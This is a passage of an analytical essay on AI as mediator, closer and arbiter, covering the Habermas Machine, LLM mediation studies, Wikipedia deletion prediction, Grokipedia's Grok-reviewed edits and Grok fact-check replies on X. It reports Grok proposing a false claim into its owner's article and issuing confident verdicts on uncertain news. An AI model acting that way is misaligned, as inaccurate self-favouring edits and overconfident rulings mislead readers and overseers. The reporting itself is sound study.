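### What counts as a reason

Ignoring value judgements is often good editing. GPT-5.5's instructions put moral and political opinions in the same category as insults and off-topic remarks. One example from that category was "Why are you defending a pedophile?", and it is hard to see what edit could answer that. A note's purpose is to help readers understand a misleading post, which it can usually do without saying whether a policy is fair.

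But values also affect which facts seem worth including. Suppose a contributor says that the note on the congestion charge is callous because it leaves out cleaners who have to drive to work at night. This moral complaint also implies that the note should cover who pays the charge. The model would probably be more likely to revise the note if the same person wrote "add the council's figures on low-paid drivers" and included a link. A good editor would recognize the factual request in the complaint, or ask what was missing. A system that adopts only well-phrased requests favours people who already know how to write notes.

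The model also has trouble with objections to having a note at all, since rewriting the note cannot satisfy them. If enough people rate the note Not Helpful for this reason, the system may produce another version, which they also have to reject. It would be better to stop revising once contributors from both camps have said the post needs no note.

A contributor who writes "Stop doing AI notes" is objecting to X's policy, so it is reasonable for the model not to change a particular note in response. But someone other than the model should count objections to AI itself, which made up about 5% of suggestions.

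Even when everyone sticks to the facts, merging can lose a point that few people raise. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 18 models summarized 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. The summaries were worse at representing people who thought their views were in the minority, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. They were also worse at representing opinions that software identified as unusual, by 0.03 to 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap.

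These differences are modest, and the scores came from a specially trained model that matched human ratings only moderately well. The pattern is still worrying for corrections, because only one person may have read the council's report. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that two summaries can be similar in meaning even when one suppresses a minority view. An automatic comparison of the old and new notes could therefore miss that the twelve junctions had been dropped.

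An alternative is to select from what people wrote instead of rewriting it. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) examines ways to choose a small set of opinions that each represent about the same number of participants, while avoiding near-duplicates. A published note has no room for several opinions, but the page where contributors rate a revision does, so X could use such a method to show a few of the objections that the model rejected there, in the objectors' own words. At least one should be an objection that cites a source, even if only one person made it, because selecting for representativeness could also leave out the twelve junctions.

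## Mediating between people who disagree

A model can merge several objections into one note without getting anyone to agree to it, but a mediator needs that agreement. For Ana and Ben to stop undoing each other's edits, both have to accept the same sentence.

A mediator usually starts by restating each position in terms that its holder would accept. Ana doubts that the council can judge its own policy, and Ben thinks the article hides a measured fall in traffic. Restating their positions helps to find the point at issue, which is narrower than whether the charge worked. Both accept that the council counted 6% fewer cars at twelve junctions, but they disagree about what this shows about the charge. If they have begun insulting each other, the mediator also has to calm the exchange. The mediator can then propose wording and report what they agree on and what they still dispute, for example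 that both accept the figure but Ben still objects to the clause about roadworks.

Most experiments with models cover only one or two of these tasks. The best known is about proposing wording.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator built mostly at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The participants never talk to each other but write privately to the system, much as the parties in some human mediations each meet the mediator alone.

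A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion, which averages 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate statements for the group. It is a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that the team trained further for this task.
3. A second version of Chinchilla predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
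4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the statements that people see. They rank these themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
5. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way. People rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule must handle near-copies, because a model can easily write the same statement several times in slightly different words. Suppose three of the five people favour lowering the voting age, and the model has written three versions of a statement supporting it. Each of the three likes a different version best, while the other two people prefer a rival statement. If only first choices counted, the rival would win with two votes. The Schulze method, one of the rules that avoid this problem, compares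 the candidates in pairs. Each of the three versions beats the rival by three to two, so one of them wins.

The Habermas Machine gives everyone's ranking equal weight, so three people can outvote two. The bridging algorithm on Community Notes would give the two camps equal weight. The Habermas Machine relies on the critiques to give the minority a second chance, and they seem to work. The team used software to place each opinion and statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

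### Preferences and changes of mind

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most came from an online crowdsourcing platform, and only 200 were in a demographically representative sample.

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators were trained and promised a generous bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

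The AI's lead over amateurs was modest, though it took seconds and they took several minutes. Its statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the team controlled for length. A separate group of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The raters saw no significant difference in two qualities that matter a great deal in a mediator: whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly and whether they included the minority's view.

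The critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because it came later and they had put work into it, so the team ran another experiment in which some of the new statements ignored the critiques. People ranked those lower than the ones that used the critiques.

The team measured a group's agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides of a question. A three-to-two split scores 20 (60 − 40), and a four-to-one split scores 60. After using the Habermas Machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. One person switching sides in a group of five typically moves the score by 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one person switching sides in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

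Agreement stayed about the same in 75 groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. But when the human mediator's statement beat the AI's, people's views converged in a similar way. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the private mediation process may cause the convergence, whether the mediator is a human or an AI.

The representative sample of 200 took part in a virtual citizens' assembly of three weekly sessions. On five of its nine questions, there was some evidence that different groups shifted their views in the same direction. For example, support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The team tested whether people were following a slant in the statements and found no significant link between the slant and the direction in which groups moved. The assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that real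 citizens' assemblies usually include, so nobody checked whether the arguments that changed people's minds were true.

### Is agreement the right goal?

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several critiques from 2025. Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not make consensus the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández argues that the optimization target, the training data and the voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also warn that such technical fixes can take the politics out of political questions.

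Palomo Hernández is right about the voting rule. The Habermas Machine team's follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, describes an earlier system that was tried with rules ranging from one that weighed everyone equally to one that counted only the most dissatisfied person. Given the same five opinions, these rules could easily choose different statements, and an organizer can't determine by experiment which rule is fair.

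Volpe's objection has less force if a statement can record a disagreement. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it describes the range of views fairly, even if they don't share all of them. But the system rewards endorsement, and people may also endorse a statement because it is vague. The follow-up essay acknowledges that in very large groups the method might produce short, bland statements with little content.

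For large groups, the essay proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results in stages. People could inspect the statement at every stage, which is an advantage over a single large summary. However, a fact that only one person knows, such as the twelve junctions, would be lost if any merger left it out.

Private mediation also has a social drawback. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. The follow-up essay agrees that people who never meet may miss the chance to build trust and empathy. This matters on a wiki, where Ana and Ben may well meet again on the next article about transport. If each writes only to a model, they might settle one sentence without learning anything about working together.

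*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that a fast mediator does not save participants any time, since they still have to read, write and come back. This is also true of wiki disputes, but a representative could accept wording Ana has never read, and she would have little reason to feel bound by it.

People may also not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which participants were less willing to join deliberation run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. They had not seen what an AI mediator would write, so experience might change their minds.

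### Opinions and encyclopedia articles

A group discussing the voting age can adopt any statement it likes, but a Wikipedia article has to reflect what reliable sources have published. Suppose Ana gets tired of arguing and accepts "Traffic fell by 6% across the city." Her agreement would count as a success for the Habermas Machine. But the council counted cars at only twelve junctions, so the sentence would still fail Wikipedia's verifiability policy, and any other editor could remove it.

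The system would also give the wrong weight to each view, because it counts the people in the discussion, while NPOV requires weighting based on reliable sources. If four of the five editors on the talk page are drivers who hate the charge, a statement that represents the group perfectly could misrepresent the published research. Raising the minority's weight from 0.29 to 0.36 would not reliably fix this, because the weight the sources support could be much higher or lower.

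Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot check facts, and that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. This limit is reasonable in an experiment about opinions, but in a dispute like Ana and Ben's, checking the source often helps the discussion progress.

The rules make one part of the job easier, though, because Ana and Ben only have to agree on a fair description of what others have said. Someone who thinks the critics are wrong may still accept the sentence "Critics attribute the fall to roadworks". A model that is good at writing statements both sides endorse should be able to suggest such wording, as long as it works from the sources as well as the two editors' comments.

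### Models in other people's quarrels

The Habermas Machine does not mediate direct exchanges between two angry people. Other researchers have tested whether models can identify when to intervene in a quarrel and what to say.

Tan, Westermann and colleagues, in *Robots in the Middle* (2024), wrote 50 short disputes about subjects such as noisy dogs and undelivered parcels. For each dispute, GPT-4o and a person each chose from 13 mediation techniques listed by Canada's Department of Justice, including narrowing the issues, shifting attention away from blame, and suggesting a break. Each then wrote a message using the techniques the person had chosen.

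Evaluators compared the model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's choice of techniques in 22 cases and the person's in 19, with nine ties. They more clearly preferred the model's writing, rating its message better in 60% of cases and at least as good in 84%. Neither the evaluators nor the people compared with the model had experience as mediators.

The evaluators marked down some human messages for assigning fault or proposing a very specific solution. In one dispute, a person wanted a picture of themselves taken off social media. The human mediator told the other party that the law required them to delete it, while GPT-4o suggested posting a picture that both would find funny. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, which is friendlier but treats what may be a legal right as something to bargain over. A mediator on a wiki would be of little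 use, however pleasant, if it never said that a source fails to support a sentence.

*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used longer disputes between real people playing a buyer and a seller. The buyer believes they ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey and received a generic one, while the seller believes the listing never mentioned Bryant. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and both can earn a bonus by reaching a deal.

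GPT-4 rated the seriousness of the situation in 1,782 of these conversations, one exchange at a time, on a scale from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended without a deal and 3.2 in those that ended with one. Part of this gap arises because the averages include the final exchanges, when a breakdown may already be obvious.

The team then had novices intervene in recorded conversations by writing a message to the buyer and seller. For 20 disputes in which both a novice and GPT-4 had intervened, 106 other people compared the two messages without knowing who had written them. Seventy-one preferred GPT-4's message and 35 preferred the novice's. However, the buyers and sellers never received these messages, so nobody knows whether they would have helped.

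In a second study, Hale and colleagues placed a novice human mediator in each of 98 live disputes. When the novices intervened, 81% of disputes ended in a deal, compared with 77% when they stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The novices also thought more highly of their own performance than the buyers and sellers did. The researchers then had GPT-4o mark where it would have intervened in the same conversations. Among the novices whose timing was most like GPT-4o's, 89% of disputes ended in a deal, compared with 71% among the others.

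This does not show that GPT-4o would have achieved the lower rate. In a friendly dispute, the novice and the model may both stay silent, which counts as a perfect match, and the buyer and seller probably reach a deal without help. A second measure avoided this problem by excluding disputes where the novice stayed silent and comparing reasons for intervening. Novices whose reasons matched GPT-4o's also had fewer failures, so the result may have some merit. Hale and colleagues say that researchers need to test a model as a mediator between two live disputants before drawing firm conclusions.

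### Simulated disputants

*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) uses 737 heated threads from the discussion site Reddit, which are closer to talk page arguments. It divides mediation into two tasks. Judgement means identifying unfair claims, emotional triggers and the points where a quarrel escalates. Steering means writing a message that calms people down and directs them back to the source of their disagreement.

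Twelve models attempted both. For each thread, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 proposed principles for good mediation, GPT-4.1 merged them, and people checked the list. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were among the twelve, so they helped write the standard for judging their own answers. A small model, LLaMA-3-8B, then scored the answers. The twelve models averaged between 7.8 and 8.4 out of 10, with Claude 4.5 Haiku and Sonnet at the top. Since no human scored the answers, it is hard to know whether such small differences mean anything.

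To see how people might respond, the team had another model write the users' replies after each intervention. They report that the mediators reduced toxicity, but their results table has no figure for threads without a mediator, so readers cannot tell by how much. They also report that the simulated users remained about as argumentative as before.

A simulated user is a poor substitute for a real one. Chatbots generally learn to be polite and cooperative, so one playing an angry Reddit user may calm down much more readily than the real person would. *Wiki-Talkie* (2026) tests models that imitate individual Wikipedia editors in talk page discussions. Better imitations would be useful for rehearsing a mediation, but the real editor could still refuse a compromise that the imitation accepts.

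The Reddit team also compared the models' messages with human ones from an earlier dataset. The models' messages were much longer, harder to read, and contained fewer questions. The human messages came from different conversations, which may explain some of the difference. Still, asking questions is how a mediator would learn that Ana mostly objects to the council grading its own policy.

*CC-Mediation* (2026), a test of mediation between people from different cultures, has a similar problem because it uses a model as the judge. For one of its measures, a model rates how closely a message matches the definition of a mediation technique, but a message could match the definition perfectly and still annoy both people.

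### Predicting how a discussion will end

If mediation fails, somebody may have to read the whole discussion and state its outcome. Researchers have tested models on the related task of predicting the outcome people reached.

Wikipedia's deletion discussions are convenient for testing whether models can predict how disputes end, because there are many of them and each ends with a short label. Editors debate for about a week whether an article should stay, and then an administrator closes the discussion. In *WiDe-analysis*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024) trained models to predict which of eight outcomes a discussion had reached. The best, a relatively small language model called RoBERTa-Large, was right 79% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o with only a few examples in its prompt. Always answering "delete" would have been right 54% of the time.

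The models' input included the comments' bolded votes, such as "keep" or "delete". When the team hid these votes, RoBERTa-Large's accuracy fell only to 73%, since the text usually makes a commenter's position clear.

The overall figure hides a large difference between easy and hard cases. RoBERTa-Large correctly identified 92% of the discussions that ended in "delete", but only 31% of those that ended in "no consensus". When it predicted "no consensus", it was right 37% of the time. *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), a later study of English, Spanish and Greek discussions, also found "no consensus" very hard to predict. On the English Wikipedia, the study's best model split its predictions for these discussions almost evenly between "no consensus", "delete" and "keep".

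Arguments over wording have less predictable outcomes. *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* (Zhou, Farag and Vlachos, 2024) predicts which of 213 Wikipedia disputes escalated, meaning that the editors asked a volunteer to mediate. GPT-4 labelled features of each discussion, such as politeness, hostility and the quality of the arguments. A simple statistical model then made the prediction from these labels and counts of certain words.

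Zhou and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen dispute that escalated higher than one that did not. This is different from accuracy. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The table includes their results for 1,000 deletion discussions that ended in either "keep" or "delete".

| Task | Measure | Best specialized model | GPT-4o alone | Simple baseline |
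|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of eight outcomes a deletion discussion reached | Accuracy | 79% | 77% | 54% |
| Whether an article was kept or deleted | AUROC | 0.921 | 0.909 | 0.5 |
| Whether a dispute escalated | AUROC | 0.708 | 0.644 | 0.5 |

Counting polite and collaborative expressions was enough to score 0.706 on predicting escalation, so GPT-4's labels added almost nothing. The model also used the entire discussion to make its prediction, but an earlier warning would be more useful to volunteer mediators. The model that predicted stale RfCs after one week came closer to providing one. Escalation also isn't always bad, since asking for a mediator may be the most sensible thing two stuck editors can do.

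All these models are old, and current ones might well predict better, but even a model that predicted perfectly would not be doing the closer's job.

### Why a forecast is not a closing decision

Suppose twelve editors want to delete an article about an engineer because they have never heard of her. Two others then find three independent biographies of her. Most discussions with a twelve-to-two split probably end in deletion, so "delete" is a sensible forecast. But a closer who follows policy should give the twelve comments little weight and find the two editors' case stronger, because Wikipedia judges whether a subject deserves an article by its coverage in independent sources.

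A model trained on past outcomes learns what closers usually did, including their mistakes. If closers tended to side with the majority when tired, the model would learn that too, and this would raise its measured accuracy. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke also cite earlier research showing that the first few votes strongly predict the final outcome. A wiki that displayed a forecast during the discussion could make this worse, because people might join the side forecast to win.

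According to Wikipedia's guidance on closing discussions, a good closer explains how they reached the decision, which gives the losing side something specific to challenge. The *WiDe-analysis* software can attach an explanation to its prediction, but a separate language model generates that explanation. Editors who refute it have therefore not necessarily found a fault in the prediction.

A general model could attempt the real task by reading the policies and weighing each argument against them. In 86% of cases, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke's best model correctly identified which of 15 policies a comment relied on, so software could sort a long discussion by policy before the closer reads it. Deciding whether the policy supports the comment is much harder, and editors would have more reason to dispute the model's answer.

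Some people object to this weighing even when a human does it. In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, Sanger argues that closers pick a winner among competing views and make no earnest attempt to represent them all. This is somewhat unfair to closers, who can find a consensus for wording that includes several views. But the objection points to a risk in automating the job, since a model that could close hundreds of discussions a day would apply one reading of policy to all of them.

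Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a model closed an RfC, gave a third opinion or mediated between editors on a wiki. Wales's experiment with ChatGPT involved feedback on a draft article, not a dispute. Wikipedia's rules would also make a trial difficult to run without the community's permission. According to *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, the rules limit comments written by language models in formal talk page debates, and editors may close a new topic if no human is willing to explain it in their own words.

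The closest thing to a trial used a tool that leaves the judgement to people. WikiConference's *Supporting deliberation and resolution on Wikipedia* (2019) describes Wikum, which lets people tag and group comments and summarize a long discussion a few comments at a time. Early studies with eight frequent closers suggested that it could help with large RfCs. MIT News reported that the researchers who studied stale RfCs also proposed tools to flag persuasive arguments and changes of opinion. A current model could probably do much of this, and a closer could check its summary against the comments.

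A proper test of a model as closer would use discussions that several experienced closers had each closed independently. This would show how often closers disagree with each other, which the deletion studies did not measure. Editors could then compare the closers' written reasons with the model's without knowing which were which. The sample should include many discussions where the majority had the weaker argument, because a model that only counts votes would fail on those.

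## Letting the model decide

Nobody seems to have tried a model as a closer on Wikipedia, but xAI has built an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, in which a model makes the final decisions. Grokipedia launched on October 27, 2025, with roughly 885,000 articles and had more than six million by August 2026. According to the European Digital Media Observatory, Elon Musk said he had asked xAI to have Grok go through Wikipedia's top million articles, correct their mistakes and add context. Grok also rules on changes that readers suggest.

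Grok had made some contested choices before any reader suggested a change. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that Grok copied some Wikipedia articles word for word and rewrote others. It was more likely to rewrite an article if Wikipedia's editors had recently been undoing each other's changes.

### The path of a suggested edit

Suppose Grokipedia's article on the city says that the congestion charge "failed to reduce traffic". Ben needs a registered account to suggest a change. He highlights the sentence and enters the change he wants in a form. His suggestion joins a queue, marked "in review". Grok then marks it "approved" or "rejected" and writes an explanation. An approved suggestion becomes "implemented" once the change is in the article. A public log on the article's page lists every suggestion with its outcome.

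Ana has no part in this. On Wikipedia she could undo Ben's edit or argue with him on the talk page, but on Grokipedia she can only file her own suggestion, which Grok also decides. Neither of them ever has to answer the other. Grok may never consider that the council is evaluating its own policy unless someone mentions it in the form.

### What Grok accepted

Hadad and colleagues collected 13,116 suggestions that 4,506 people made in the first four weeks. The suggestions concerned only 4,730 pages, well under 1% of the site. The pages that drew the most contributors included those on Musk and his companies, Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin, COVID-19 and climate change. Over the same weeks, Wikipedia's editors concentrated mostly on news events such as deaths and political appointments. The pattern may not have lasted, but it suggests that people brought Grok long-running arguments from the start.

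The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University later analysed Grok's decisions. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok accepted 70% of suggestions from people and about two thirds of its own. Grok's own suggestions increased sharply in December 2025 and came to make up more than three quarters of the total. At those rates, Grok would have proposed about three in four of the changes it accepted.

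Grok rejected a third of its own ideas, so the review was more than a formality. But a model that makes a mistake when proposing a change may well repeat it during review. On January 31, 2026, a day after the release of a new batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned him. The new batch mentioned him several times. A person with the files open would have caught the error immediately, but the same model might not catch it on review if it relied on the same posts and search results.

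Grok's review was at its most sensible in another case, involving Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of the US Congress. She had refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters, citing his "sexually exploitative rhetoric". Grok suggested adding this to her article and then rejected the suggestion, partly because it would "dilute focus on notable events with transient social media engagement". A Wikipedia editor could easily have made the same argument about undue weight. But Grok also called the incident a "minor interpersonal conflict". Someone who considers a congresswoman's complaint about sexual rhetoric serious would want to dispute that description, and Grokipedia has no discussion where they could do so.

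*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examines the largest set of decisions, covering 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages. Grok and a related automated account had made 57.8% of the suggestions. The site tagged 97% of all the suggestions as updates to information, and Grok had accepted 76.5% of these before the end of April 2026.

DiResta and Robertson call the tagged suggestions factual corrections and take their number as a sign that spam had not overwhelmed the queue. They are probably right about spam, but the tag describes the type of change, not its quality, so Ben's claim that the charge reduced traffic would also count as an update to information.

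The acceptance rates don't show how often Grok decided correctly. If most suggestions were good, a reviewer that approved everything would appear to perform very well. Experienced Wikipedia editors could check Grok's accuracy by deciding a random sample of the same suggestions without seeing its answers. xAI could also run a cheaper test by giving Grok Ana's and Ben's sentences in separate reviews of the same article. If Grok approved both, its decisions would depend mostly on who had asked last.

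### What the system does well

In the first few months, the median suggestion received a decision from Grok in about three minutes, according to the Tow Center's data. Many of Wikipedia's RfCs, by contrast, have gone stale. Many corrections don't need a discussion, and if an article gives the wrong year for an election, there is little reason to make the person who noticed it wait.

Grok also gives a reason for each decision, which is more than writers get from the template messages that Wales complained about. An explanation of why a particular change failed is useful even to a writer who disagrees with it.

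Anyone who registers can make a suggestion without having to win over regular editors who have known each other for years. The Tow Center found real corrections in the logs, but also spam, vandalism and attempts to slant articles politically. Hart (2025), in *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, thought the site was already a mess and that opening it to suggestions made it worse.

Evidence on the articles themselves is also mixed. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) found many errors but thought Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia, because AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. That is a good reason to have a model search for material, but it doesn't show that the model should decide what goes in.

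A stated reason is also less useful when there is nobody to appeal to. Ben cannot challenge Grok's explanation in front of other editors, as he could a closer's. He can only rewrite his suggestion and resubmit it. He may come back with better evidence, which would be good, but he may also just learn which phrases get suggestions approved. The people with the most patience for that are often those with the strongest views.

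### A log that changed afterwards

The public log could have made up for some of this by letting outsiders check Grok's decisions, but DiResta and Robertson found it unreliable. Grokipedia ties each suggestion to the text that its author highlighted. Around March 14, 2026, the site seems to have gone through a mass rewrite, and many of those passages no longer existed in their old form. The log then listed suggestions as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found", even though Grok had accepted them months earlier.

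The article on the actress Prunella Scales shows how misleading this was. The Tow Center's archive lists ten suggestions from the launch week as approved. By August, the live log showed nine of them as rejected, although the article appeared to contain the changes. Anyone who had made one of those nine suggestions could reasonably conclude that Grok had rejected their work.

If DiResta and Robertson's 76.5% comes from the log as it stood in August, it counts some accepted suggestions as rejections because of the relabelling, so the true acceptance rate was probably higher. Researchers can correct for this only if somebody saved an earlier copy, as the Tow Center did by collecting data from a public feed of edits. That feed was still working on January 12, but by March 5 its page returned an error.

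Approved suggestions had meanwhile stopped changing the articles. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports from the same analysis that the log shows no implemented suggestions after March 22, and that 8,658 approved ones never reached the text. On April 24, Grok approved 12 suggestions for the article on ChatGPT the same day people made them, but those approvals probably didn't change the article.

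### The halt in April

DiResta and Robertson found that Grok made no decisions after about April 25. When they published in August, 13,002 suggestions were still in review. The main text was unchanged on all of the roughly 480 pages that had archived copies from both before and after April 24.

They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested a fact nobody could dispute, that SpaceX had gone public. Other people had been suggesting this since the day after the share sale on June 12, and all of their suggestions were still waiting. Articles on politicians from both American parties and on a second-division football club had also stalled.

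The size of the backlog suggests it began to build before the halt. After April, people sent in an average of 216 suggestions a week, or about 3,000 by the start of August. Unless that average leaves some out, about 10,000 of the 13,002 suggestions in the backlog must have arrived before the halt. Grok would then have been leaving thousands of suggestions undecided while it approved others within the day.

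xAI did not announce any of this. The form still accepted suggestions, so contributors had to work out for themselves that nothing was happening. One frequent contributor wrote in mid-June that reviews had been stuck for more than 50 days, and that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but could not tell him more.

Thirteen people made 42.6% of all the human suggestions in the Grokipedia sample, nearly 40,000, and the most active submitted over 8,000 corrections. Wikipedia editors this committed can mediate disputes, close discussions and help change the rules. The Grokipedia contributors had no more say than someone filing a first suggestion, and they could not keep the site going when Grok stopped.

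By September 30, Grok was again checking some articles and processing users' suggestions, according to CHIP Online's Turkish report *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). Decisions used to take three minutes, but someone who filed a correction at the end of April may have waited five months for one.

### Would a better model have helped?

A better model would probably not have suggested that the Epstein files never mentioned Musk, and it would make fewer bad decisions about sources and weight. Models have improved quickly since Grokipedia launched. But even a model with perfect judgment would have left 13,002 suggestions waiting if xAI had switched off the review, and it could not have stopped the log from showing an accepted correction as rejected.

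Those failures came from the institution around the model, and most of the remedies are ordinary. xAI could keep a permanent record of each decision and the text it applied to, and list any later change as a separate entry. It could use a banner to tell contributors that reviews have stopped. Appeals would be harder to provide because they need people who can overrule Grok, and xAI would have to choose those people or let contributors elect them. The thirteen most active contributors would be obvious candidates, although someone would have to check that they were not just the most determined partisans.

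Wikipedia also has delays, because its volunteers get tired or lose interest. But if one closer leaves, another can take the case, and other editors can usually still correct the article in the meantime. Grokipedia had a single reviewer, so all its articles stopped changing at the same time.

The effects also spread beyond the site. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had far more, about 25 million. Still, a person whose Grokipedia biography contained an error had no way to correct it during the halt, even if a chatbot was repeating it to people who had never visited the site.

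### Asking Grok to rule on a post

Many more people use X to ask Grok for a ruling. They only have to reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok answers publicly underneath. The answer isn't binding, since the post stays up and its writer can ignore the reply. Grok is therefore an adviser, although people who tag it during an argument are often hoping for an arbiter.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 fact-check requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, two AI bots on X, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) took a 10% random sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that used one of a few phrases such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies about 8,000 such requests a day.

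Some people tag Grok mainly to mock whoever wrote the post. Wack and Warren had a Claude model sort the requests, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Leaving these out made little difference to the main results.

Wack and Warren also looked up the same posts in the Community Notes data. After they removed deleted posts and replies within conversations, they had 29,294 posts and 36,675 requests.

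| | Grok's replies | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One model | Contributors who usually disagree |
| Coverage | An answer to at least 83% of requests | A displayed note on 3.3% of posts |
| Typical speed | 59 seconds after the request | 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok |
| Can publicly confirm that a post is true | Yes | No |

The last row matters because people who doubt an accurate post can get an answer from Grok that Community Notes would never show them. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts to be true, counting only those where it answered true or false. X lets contributors write notes saying that a post is not misleading, but its rules prevent these notes from appearing under posts. Contributors had written 2,981 of them on the posts in the sample, and raters marked them Helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%).

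The two systems also mostly deal with different posts. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about, for any reason, and found that only 7,745 (11%) overlapped with Community Notes. Grok's replies often reached few readers, whereas a displayed note appears to everyone who sees the post.

### How good are the verdicts?

The best available test of accuracy, from a later version of Renault and colleagues' study, used 188 posts that three professional fact-checkers had each rated. Wack and Warren report that Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

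On this evidence, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker would, which is impressive for an answer that takes a minute. We therefore can't conclude that it is wrong about 42% of posts. Many of the posts probably have no obvious verdict, either because they mix true and false claims or because they are accurate but leave something out. A one-word ruling on such a post implies more certainty than even professionals can offer.

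Among posts that Grok judged false, 7.0% had a displayed note calling them misleading, compared with 1.6% of those it judged true. These rates imply that when a post had a displayed note and Grok gave a clear verdict, the two agreed about four times in five. Some of the conflicts were only apparent, since 37.4% of the notes on posts that Grok judged true addressed framing, missing context or side details rather than the main claim. For example, the claim "Traffic fell by 6% at twelve junctions" could be true, but the post could still need a note if it showed a photo of an empty street.

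Wack and Warren also had Perplexity judge a sample of the posts. It agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Grok was therefore unlikely to be answering at random or agreeing with whoever asked, but two models that search the same web can easily make the same mistake.

Readers often have little to check an answer against. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. X requires a link from every AI note writer, so it could reasonably require one from Grok. If the reply linked to the council's report, a reader could find the twelve junctions there, whatever verdict Grok had given.

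### Rulings on breaking news

Grok's speed is least useful when reliable evidence is not yet available. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how Grok struggled in June 2025, when AI-generated footage of fake strikes and recycled war videos spread on X. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that manipulated content reached far more people in the war that began in February 2026 than in earlier conflicts.

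In the first hour after a strike, often nobody knows what happened, but Grok rarely said so. In Wack and Warren's sample, which mostly predates the 2026 war, it declined to rule on only 2.1% of the posts it answered, though it gave a mixed or partial answer on another 20.0%. A person checking a video might look for the original or wait for a second source, and Grok could do something similar by saying when to ask again.

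People can also ask Grok about the same post many times and get a new answer each time. Indicator's public tracker of the posts that draw the most requests shows the median of Grok's replies. Indicator strongly advises against relying on a single answer about fast-moving news or images of conflict, but considers Grok more often right than wrong over many posts. Using the verdicts in aggregate is sensible, but the person in the argument sees only one. X could show the earlier answers alongside each new one, so that nobody could keep asking until Grok agreed with them and then share only that reply.

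### Who accepts the ruling

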